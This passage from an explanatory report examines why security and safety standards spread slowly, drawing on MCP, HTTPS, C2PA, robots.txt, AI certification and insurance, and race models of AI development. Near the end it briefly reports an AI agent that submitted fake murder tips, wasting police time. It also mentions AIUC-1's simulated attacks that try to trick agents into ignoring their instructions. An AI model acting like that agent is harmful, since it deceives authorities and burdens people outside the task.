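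They described other ways past the threshold, including mandates, subsidies, bundling security with something people already want, and starting inside a single organisation. SSH, a protocol for controlling a distant computer, took the last route. People mostly used it to reach their own organisation's machines, so an organisation got nearly the full benefit by switching alone. SSH also benefited from bundling. Rosasco and Larochelle found in *Lessons from the Success of SSH* that it did the same job as telnet, the insecure program it largely replaced, and was easier to use.

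Bundling and local adoption don't always lead to wider use. Companies adopted IPsec, a general protocol for protecting internet traffic, on their private networks. Outsiders gained nothing from this, so it gave them no reason to adopt IPsec themselves. Its designers also bundled it into IPv6, the next version of the Internet Protocol, but IPv6 was itself slow to spread.

HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that delivers web pages, was slow to spread. In 2006 a website needed a certificate that cost between 20 and nearly 1,000 dollars, and visitors could not reliably tell which sites should have one. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it became common among merchants and banks but was rare elsewhere. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

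The software company TinyFish attributes the later spread of HTTPS to free certificates, warnings in Google's Chrome browser and better search rankings for sites that adopted it, all of which arrived within four years. Chrome had about 54 percent of the browser market at the time. TinyFish's article is a commentary and can't separate the three effects, but each fits the model. Free certificates removed a cost, and the warnings and rankings meant that insecure sites lost visitors. TinyFish contrasts this with the system that directs traffic between networks, whose security gaps engineers have understood for decades. No single company has the leverage over network operators that Google had over websites through Chrome.

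For MCP, a hosting company can have some of that leverage, because its default settings apply to every customer. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 servers from two public directories and reached 76. Smithery, a platform that puts a login in front of its customers' servers, hosted 56 of them. None of these was open, since 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, seven were open. The sample is small, and Sohail acknowledges that developers who care about security may be more likely to choose Smithery. Still, a developer who never thinks about authentication is much safer on a platform that turns it on by default.

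The logins also prevented Sohail's scanner from examining the tools on 63 of the 76 servers, which made it harder to check for other protections.

### Credentials that vanish on upload

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed "content credentials" to pictures and other media. The credentials can record where a picture came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. For the credentials to help viewers, the makers of cameras and software must attach them, platforms must preserve them when people upload files, and viewers or their apps must check them. If half of each group did its part, independently of the others, one viewing in eight would benefit. A camera maker therefore gets little in return until platforms and viewers act too.

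Makers of cameras and image software were the first to adopt credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera with credentials in October 2023, Adobe has built them into its Creative Cloud software, and image generators attach them to their output. But screenshots and most upload paths still remove them, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms may lose them when re-encoding uploaded files. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the tagging of AI-generated content as limited but growing, and most common for images. The most important figure is how many pictures still have their credentials when people see them, and there seems to be no good public estimate of it.

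A picture without credentials, like an unsigned email, is hard to judge. It may be a fake whose label someone removed, or an ordinary photograph from an older phone. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that checkers would have to treat missing credentials as suspicious to deter people from removing labels, and that genuine pictures would then need credentials too. While few cameras attach credentials, such a rule would cast doubt on nearly every real photograph.

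The benefits are also uneven. A newspaper can use credentials to verify pictures from its own photographers even if nobody else adopts them, so C2PA could spread within news organisations much as SSH spread within companies. The developer of an image generator, however, pays for labels that some of its customers would prefer not to have, and most of the people the labels protect from deception are not its customers.

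Even if everyone adopted C2PA, it would not prove that a picture is genuine. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the C2PA specifications guarantee only that tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file can be detected. Some advocates have claimed that C2PA does more than this.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

Robots.txt, a convention dating from 1994, benefits website owners but puts almost all the burden on the operators of crawlers, programs that collect web pages for search engines or AI developers. A website's owner posts a small text file of that name, stating which crawlers may fetch which pages and how long they should wait between visits. Writing the file takes almost no effort, but a crawler's operator gives up data by obeying it. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it.

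Websites have been quick to restrict AI crawlers, which takes them little effort. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in major training collections covered by these restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than 5 percent. For the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter.

Crawlers' behaviour is more mixed. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded visits to 36 websites run by their university over 40 days in early 2025, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. This fits the incentives, because a crawler loses less by slowing down than by skipping pages it wants. Bots that analyse sites for search marketing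 complied most, and search engine crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and AI data collectors fell in between, while AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Other evidence is more favorable to the large AI developers. Kim and colleagues cite a small earlier study in which six of seven AI bots obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, did not obey it, and ByteDance had made no such promise. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the operators whose crawlers earlier research found to comply.

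These findings can be reconciled because operators face different risks. A well-known company that has publicly promised to follow the rules risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit, if a website's logs record its bot breaking them. An obscure operator risks much less and can send its bot under a false name. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the apparent violations by bots that otherwise comply to such impostors. Operators whose bots give no name are even harder to hold accountable.

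Websites also have limited power to retaliate. They have traditionally tolerated search crawlers because search engines send them visitors, but this exchange may be getting worse for them. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one, though Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. If a crawler is used for both search and AI training, a small site that blocks it to protect its text may become harder to find.

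### Is the lag just immaturity?

MCP is only two years old, and its security may not have caught up yet. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The first version suited servers on a user's own machine, the maintainers have repeatedly strengthened the access rules, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. HTTPS was also rare outside commerce for years before it became normal.

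But HTTPS was already more than ten years old in 2006. It spread more widely after it became easier to adopt and going without it became a greater disadvantage. robots.txt is over thirty years old, and compliance still depends on how much a rule burdens the crawler. Time alone has not brought DNSSEC into general use either. Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira, in *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, later named it among the technologies held back because they cost more than they are worth to early adopters.

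Immaturity also doesn't easily explain why things of the same age differ. The servers in Sohail's sample all used the same young protocol, yet open ones appeared only outside Smithery. The bots in Kim and colleagues' study encountered the lenient and strict rules within a few weeks of each other, so their operators had little time to mature in between.

MCP's newness probably explains why its first version had no access rules and why so many of its servers are experiments. Incentives better explain which protections developers leave out once the rules exist. We can't tell from the scans by Zhou and colleagues and by Padilla whether the lag is shrinking, because they drew on different samples and measured different things. A better test would be to repeat one of the scans after clients start rejecting login responses that lack the service's name. If incentives are the main cause, that omission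 should quickly become rare, while flaws that don't interrupt the connection should persist.

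## How much safety buyers, certificates and insurers pay for

In the ten-firm example, any reward above 5 led a firm to adopt the safety standard. Customers are the most obvious source of such a reward. A bank that wants a chatbot for its website would presumably pay more for one that is less likely to leak account details, but only if it can tell which one that is.

George Akerlof described this difficulty in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. A seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and a buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer still less.

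An AI vendor also decides how good its product will be. Suppose a chatbot is worth 100 to a business customer if the vendor tested it carefully and 50 if it didn't. Each customer costs the vendor 70 with careful testing and 40 without it. If customers could see the difference, a careful vendor would charge 100 and earn 30, and a careless one would charge 50 and earn 10. If customers can't see it, both chatbots sell at the same price and any vendor can save 30 by skipping the tests. Customers who understand this will pay only 50, so every vendor is careless and earns 10.

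Better information can be worth money even if the product stays the same. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by the buyer's aversion to risk. With an expected return of 10, a standard deviation of 8 and a risk aversion of 0.5, the investment is worth 6. Evidence that halved the standard deviation would raise the value to 8, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to 2 for it.

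### When a certificate separates careful firms from careless ones

Certification by a third party can supply such evidence, but careless firms want certificates too. In the 1970s, Michael Spence used the example of educational qualifications to work out when such a signal can be trusted. The extra income from a certificate must be more than it costs a careful firm to get one, and less than it costs a careless firm.

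In the chatbot market, a trusted certificate would raise the price from 50 to 100. Suppose the auditor tests the chatbot itself, at unpredictable times. Passing costs a careful vendor 10 per customer, while a careless vendor would have to spend 60 to disguise its product's faults. The careful vendor earns 100 − 70 − 10 = 20 with the certificate. The careless vendor would earn 100 − 40 − 60 = 0 with it and 10 without it, so it doesn't apply. But it could earn 20 if it started testing properly. A certificate that only careful vendors find worth getting can therefore make products safer as well as inform buyers.

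Now suppose the auditor only reads documents, and a consultant will write convincing ones for 25. A careless vendor with a certificate earns 100 − 40 − 25 = 35, which is more than the careful vendor's 20, so vendors stop testing and buy paperwork instead. Once half of the certified chatbots come from careless vendors, customers will pay only 75 for one, and a careful vendor loses 5 on each sale.

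A certificate can also fail to identify careful firms. If every firm pays the same audit fee, a careful vendor with a quarter of the customers pays 40 per customer instead of 10. It would lose money by applying, so it would go without a certificate because of its size.

Vendors can do without an auditor if they promise to pay for any damage. Tomei and colleagues note that AI suppliers have resorted to such promises, called unlimited indemnities, to keep up their sales. If a careful chatbot causes its customer an average of 5 in damage and a careless one causes 55, the promise costs the careless vendor more, which lets buyers tell the two vendors apart. But the promise is worth only what the vendor can afford to pay, and it covers only the customer.

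### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 but doesn't certify anyone, so companies hire private auditors. One of these, Sensiba, describes its procedure in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Its auditors first read the company's documents, then examine how the company has put its management system into practice, including the controls listed in an annex to the standard. These controls cover policies, responsibilities, impact assessments, data, transparency and dealings with other companies, according to *LAAF* (2026). The company must correct any major failing before Sensiba certifies it. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter audit every year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026).

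An auditor reviewing a company that uses a chatbot to screen job applicants might ask to see the risk assessment, find out who approved it and check what the company did about complaints. The standard does not require the auditor to run a thousand applications through the chatbot and count the mistakes. A separate standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025 and sets requirements for auditors' competence and rigour (ISO, 2025). According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, even that standard includes the caveat that a certificate is not an endorsement of any particular system.

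The certificate may also cover only part of a company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the first major cloud provider to announce one, in November 2024, and it lists four services that the certificate covers. A year later, AWS passed its first annual audit with no findings. Customers can't rely on the certificate or the audit for other AWS services.

Few organisations seem to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate so far. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026, and NovelVista, a training company, cited estimates of about 350 by the middle of the year. These figures are rough and come from companies with something to sell, but they suggest hundreds of organisations rather than thousands. The official annual count of certificates first included the standard in its end-of-2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*. The same survey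 found 1.6 million certificates for ISO 9001, a general quality management standard that is decades older.

Most of the biggest suppliers hold the certificate. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, lists Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. It says the certificate is valuable to nervous corporate customers because an outsider has examined how the supplier manages AI. It also expects large companies to afford several overlapping standards more easily than small vendors, which may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

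A certificate that both OpenAI and Anthropic have does little to help a buyer choose between them. It is more useful for ruling out an unknown supplier. It is unclear how often buyers require the certificate or pay more to a supplier that has it. Claims that it wins contracts come mostly from firms that sell certification or help with it, and there seem to be no independent figures.

The certificate probably separates organised companies from disorganised ones, because a company that already lists its AI systems and reviews their risks has less work to do before an audit than one that has never tried. But an organised company is not necessarily careful. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the standard leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A company can therefore assess a risk properly, record it, decide to accept it and still pass the audit.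 Some companies may do less, since firms in older industries have sometimes adopted management standards mainly on paper.

### Do AI standards change what companies spend?

*Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) tests whether AI standards affect companies' investment, using standards from the international committees that the US government considers important for AI. These committees may be busiest when an industry is already booming, so simply comparing investment before and after a standard appears would be misleading. Canayaz and Wang therefore needed something that changes the number of standards for reasons unrelated to business conditions.

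Canayaz and Wang used the regular changes in the United Nations Security Council's temporary members to predict the number of standards. Earlier research found that countries receive more aid from the permanent members while they hold a temporary seat. Canayaz and Wang observed that when the temporary members change, the number of standards from committees led by a permanent member also changes, apparently because more or fewer of the countries on those committees sympathise with that member. They then tested whether companies invested more when the predicted number of standards was higher.

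The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much something normally varies. When committees led by the United States published one standard deviation more AI standards, research spending at the average American company rose by 0.24 standard deviations relative to companies in other countries that lead committees. The same increase in standards for exchanging data raised research spending by 0.12 standard deviations, while one in privacy standards lowered it by 0.61.

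This contrast fits the distinction between compatibility standards, which mostly benefit adopters, and standards that restrain adopters for the sake of others. But the study's design works only if changes on the Security Council affect companies through standards alone. Countries that receive more aid may also buy more from the donors' companies. Canayaz and Wang also measured the publication of standards and companies' spending, but not adoption or harm. Research spending could fall after a privacy standard because companies dropped intrusive projects, which may have been the standard's purpose.

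### One model provider and several travel agencies

Even without a certificate, buyers can reward safety if they notice accidents and take their business elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety this pressure would produce when one company supplies an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot gives bad advice loses reputation or pays a penalty, so it has a reason to prevent such errors.

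Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale, apart from the fee, is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

where *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for selling holidays than the agency's own. The term with *b* is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and *β* sets how quickly it falls. The rest of the cost, *a*, would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

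Each agency adds training until another unit would cost more than it saves. If the provider has done more training, the agency does that much less, and the total stays the same. The total rises only when the provider alone does more than the agency would have wanted.

#### Why the agencies can spend more than the industry would like

Lower costs let an agency sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose five agencies each sell 100 holidays, and their products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). If one agency's safety work reduces its cost per sale by 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that its profit rises by about 117. Its four rivals together lose about 67, so the industry as a whole gains only 50. If the safety work costs 80, the agency will do it, even though this lowers the agencies' combined profit.

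This spending is excessive only from the industry's point of view. Customers gain about 75 from the lower prices, which brings the total benefit to 125, and the agency spends slightly less than that total would justify. Competition pushes safety spending above the level that is best for firms and customers together only when products are very similar or there are many agencies.

#### Why the provider may spend too little

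The provider's training benefits every agency, but the provider has to recover the cost through fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider 30 and save each of the five agencies 10. If the provider can bargain for half of each saving, it would collect only 25, so it doesn't do the extra training. If each agency paid 7 more in fees, the provider would cover its cost and each agency would still gain 3. But each agency bargains alone, after the provider has set its training budget.

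The harm this does depends on whether the agencies add training of their own. If they do, they make up the shortfall, but five firms waste money by each paying for similar work. If they don't, the chatbots end up less safe. There may also be no shortfall. An agency will pay for a safer model partly because it hopes to take profit from its rivals, so a provider with strong bargaining power can even provide more safety than maximises the industry's profit.

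#### What more competition does

Competing agencies spend more on safety than the industry would like, but more competition does not necessarily lead to more safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to markets with different numbers of agencies. It again assumes a product similarity of 0.5, and it assumes that *β* is 1 and that the agencies add training of their own. It sets the level that each agency chooses in a market of two at 100. "Market welfare" means all the firms' profits plus the customers' gains from what they buy.

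| Agencies | Safety level they choose | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With ten agencies, the safety level they choose is twice what would maximise industry profit, compared with 15 percent above it when there are two. Ten agencies still choose a level a third lower than two do, because each sells less and so gains less from reducing its cost per sale. Making the products more similar first lowers the agencies' chosen level and then raises it. If the number of agencies keeps growing, the provider eventually does all the safety training itself, because it can spread the work over so many customers, and adding agencies beyond that point increases safety.

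#### Accidents the model leaves out

Tsoy's model covers common, modest failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which decline smoothly as a company adds training data. It excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that the agencies are alike, that access to the AI model doesn't let any of them drive the others out of business, and that accidents harm the firms. In a market where nobody can trace bad advice to a chatbot, the advice doesn't harm the firms, so they lose the incentive to make the chatbot safer.

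In the main model, only the agencies bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the agencies for it. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent the accidents. If training mostly can't prevent them, the new liability makes the whole business less profitable, and safety spending can fall. Market welfare, as the table uses the term, excludes customers' uncompensated harm. An extension includes this harm, but no version of the model includes harm to people who never deal with a travel agency.

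### How an insurer could reward a standard

Liability can make a firm pay for harm to others, and insurance turns that risk into a yearly premium. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a 50 million dollar claim. The average cost is 1 million dollars a year, and an insurer might charge 1.2 million to cover its expenses and profit. If companies that follow a certain standard have half as many accidents, the insurer can offer them the same cover for 600,000. The standard is then worth up to 600,000 dollars a year to the company, however many competitors adopt it.

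Insurance also weakens the company's reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. Insurers can make the customer pay the first part of each loss, base each customer's premium on its risk, monitor its behaviour, refuse cover to firms that don't follow a standard, or refuse to pay when a customer has broken the policy's terms. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But insurers have undercharged risky customers to win their business, and have encouraged box-ticking.

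In an example from Tomei and colleagues, insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, and owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get a better price. Insurers can inspect a roof, though, and have long experience of how storms damage poor ones.

Trout sees the most room for improvement where a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. A developer with $1 billion in assets loses no more from a $10 billion accident than from a $1 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the larger accident and little reason to insure against it. Trout argues for a law requiring leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

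### What insurers now cover

Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. General liability policies cover a business that injures somebody or damages property. Until recently they did not mention AI, so they often covered AI-related harm by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001, published optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further, introducing an "absolute" exclusion for any claim attributable to the use or development of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general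 liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts similar clauses in other kinds of policy, such as those that protect company directors.

Filing a clause allows an insurer to use it but doesn't put it in every policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue over coverage after a loss.

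To reward companies for following a safety standard, an insurer has to cover AI explicitly and charge careful customers less. If a policy doesn't mention AI, a company with excellent safeguards pays the same premium as one with none, and if the policy excludes AI, neither company is covered for AI-related losses.

A few insurers do cover AI risks. The reinsurer Munich Re sells policies against errors by AI models, with limits of up to 50 million dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most of today's leading models, since even their developers can't fully explain them.

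The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) provides the closest link between insurance and a safety standard. It launched publicly in July 2025 with 15 million dollars from investors and, Fortune (2025) reported, aimed to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has six principles, covering failures such as invented answers and attacks that trick an agent into ignoring its instructions. LRQA, an assurance firm that works with AIUC, says certified companies undergo an audit of their policies and safeguards and thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain insurance based on the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* puts the number of simulations at more than 5,000.

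AIUC-1 tests what an agent does, so a careless company should find it harder to fake than an audit of management procedures. Since June 2026, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's security registry have been able to display the AIUC-1 mark there, where customers can look for it (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass, so it earns more if more companies pass. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers paid them. AIUC's founders reply that claims against certified agents would cost the company money. That is an advantage over an auditor that only collects a fee, but its size depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. There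 is not yet a long enough record of claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer accidents.

### Losses that insurers can't price

An insurer can offer a discount for following a standard only if it can estimate roughly how much the standard reduces losses. For common accidents, it can compare the claims of firms that follow the standard with those of firms that don't, but rare accidents leave it very few claims to compare. If a 10 billion dollar accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its average yearly cost is 10 million dollars. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average is 1 million. An insurer could hardly tell which chance is right from ten years without an accident, because such a record is 99 percent likely at the higher chance and 99.9 percent likely at the lower one.

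Insurers' experience with other digital risks may not help them much with AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with data on AI risk, said ordinary cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally has an interest in showing that insurers need new data, but even a much lower figure would be a problem for an insurer that hoped to reuse its cybersecurity questionnaire.

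Shared technology makes large losses more likely for insurers. For example, an insurer with 100 customers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a 50 million dollar claim, would pay an average of 50 million dollars a year. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance of five or more claims in one year is only about 0.3 percent. But if all 100 rely on the same AI model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of paying 5 billion dollars. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in reserve. Tomei and colleagues identify such cascading failures as a serious obstacle to AI insurance.

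George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Hindustan Times that the largest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Smaller policies may still be useful as signals. According to the same article, even a policy that covers far less than the potential loss shows that an outsider has examined the risk and put money behind its judgement.

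Insurers don't pay for harm that nobody can trace to a developer. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack but nobody can establish which chatbot, or whether it made a difference, the victims can't hold a developer liable. The insurer therefore has no reason to charge careless developers more for this risk.

### Customers and strangers

Even if a certificate let customers verify safety perfectly, they would pay for it only to the extent that it benefits them. Suppose two safety measures each cost a chatbot vendor 30 per customer. One prevents wrong answers that would cost the customer 50. The other saves the customer only 2 but prevents 200 of harm to people who don't buy from the vendor. Customers who can verify both measures will pay up to 50 for the first and 2 for the second, so the vendor adopts only the first, although the second does far more good.

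Customers quickly notice when an AI system gives bad advice, loses their data or makes an unauthorised payment. Tsoy's travel agencies work to prevent these failures, and buyers of certified products mostly worry about them. Trout finds that insurers can add relatively little here, because customers' reactions already reinforce the threat of a lawsuit.

Other harms mostly affect people who weren't part of the sale. The Hindustan Times mentions an AI agent that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders, wasting the time of police who weren't its developer's customers. A business may pay to avoid such harms if it fears a lawsuit or a scandal, but how much it pays will depend on its own risk rather than the size of the damage.

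Some harms fall between these cases because customers share them with others. For example, a company's unprotected server can expose the records of the people it serves. Buyers and insurers will pay for part of the protection against such harms.

Buyers, certificates and insurers would give developers little financial reason to prevent a biological attack that an AI model made easier. Almost all the victims would have no dealings with the developer, the damage could exceed the limit of any insurance policy and the developer's own assets, and investigators might never prove that the model had helped. While a developer tests for this danger, its customers can also buy from a competitor that skipped the test.

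## When racing pays: game models of competition and safety

A developer that stops to test a model loses time and money, and the delay hurts it more when a rival is close behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that this pressure can make developers' systems less safe than the developers themselves want. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

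The argument starts from the premise that a careful developer spends more on data and testing, accepts limits on its products and sometimes turns down profitable work. For example, a self-driving car limited to low speeds is safer, but fewer people will want it.

They then assume that moving early is an advantage. The first company to offer a new kind of AI system can sign up customers who will later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

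They also assume that buyers, courts and regulators don't make a developer bear the full cost of an unsafe product.

Finally, rivals respond to each other. Suppose three developers each plan six months of testing for similar models, and one cuts its testing to three months to release first. To avoid falling behind, the other two do the same. None of them gains a lead, but all three release models with half the testing they planned. Each would have preferred that all three test for six months, because an accident could still bring lawsuits and lost customers, and because the people who run AI companies generally don't want to hurt anyone.

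Askell and colleagues concede that being early may not benefit a company. A late entrant can learn from the first company's mistakes, and some research suggests that this is often a bigger advantage than being early. They present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic cases, where the first company gains at least a moderate advantage.

Competition often has this structure without harming the public. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers benefit. Drug companies also want to be first, yet they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and buyers keep safety above a minimum level in established industries. If so, the weakness of those pressures in AI matters at least as much to their argument as the strength of the competition.

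### Stag hunts, and five ways to make care pay

Suppose two developers each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gets 2 more by cutting corners if its rival is careful and 4 more if its rival isn't. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that was certain its rival would be careful would still cut corners.

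Suppose some customers desert a developer that is less careful than its rival, so that the payoff from cutting corners alone falls from 12 to 8. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all help, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but will go after a hare if he doubts the others. Similarly, a developer does best by being careful if its rival is careful (10 against 8), and by cutting corners if its rival does (4 against 0). It is an equilibrium for both to be careful, and also for both to cut corners. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

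Let *p* be the chance that a developer gives to its rival being careful. Being careful pays if

10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is *p* itself, and each of the others is a change in one of the four payoffs.

| Factor | Change in the example | Trust needed for care to pay |
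|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 67% |
| High trust | *p* rises from 60% to 70% | 67%, which *p* now exceeds |
| Shared upside: both gain more if both are careful | 10 becomes 12 | 50% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Low advantage: cutting corners alone pays less | 8 becomes 6 | 50% |
| Shared downside: both do worse if both cut corners | 4 becomes 2 | 50% |

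Many real measures change two payoffs at once. In the stag hunt, a fine of 2 for cutting corners lowers the 8 to 6 and the 4 to 2, which reduces the trust needed to 33 percent. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the fine must exceed 2 to make care the best reply to a careful rival, and 4 to make it the best reply whatever the rival does. The stag hunt is easier to solve because reassurance alone can be enough.

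If one developer shows that it expects to cooperate, its rival has more reason to do the same, and signs of distrust likewise encourage distrust.

### Armstrong's race

A developer chooses how careful to be as well as whether to be careful at all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice for *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*. It then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

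The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that goes down to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. A win succeeds 80 percent of the time, so this gains the team about 0.008. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. Cutting pays, and it keeps paying until both teams reach 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. The general rule is

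*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

with a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
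| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, because losing to a rival matters less. A higher *µ*, which means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, also always reduces it. With two hostile teams, raising *µ* to 2 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero if the teams have no information, and from 67 to 42 percent if they have full information.

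More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Such a team takes chances mainly when its capability is low, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20 percent chance of success to watching its rival succeed. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all. With a smaller lead, the leader would lower its safety level further.

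*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which information can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners to win. In both models the information is about capability. Evidence of a rival's precautions can instead build the trust that players need to cooperate in a stag hunt.

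The percentages depend on arbitrary units and don't estimate the real chance of a disaster. Only the direction of each effect applies outside the model, and even that depends on strong assumptions, such as a single winner and a choice that nobody can revise.

### A safety advance that raises the risk

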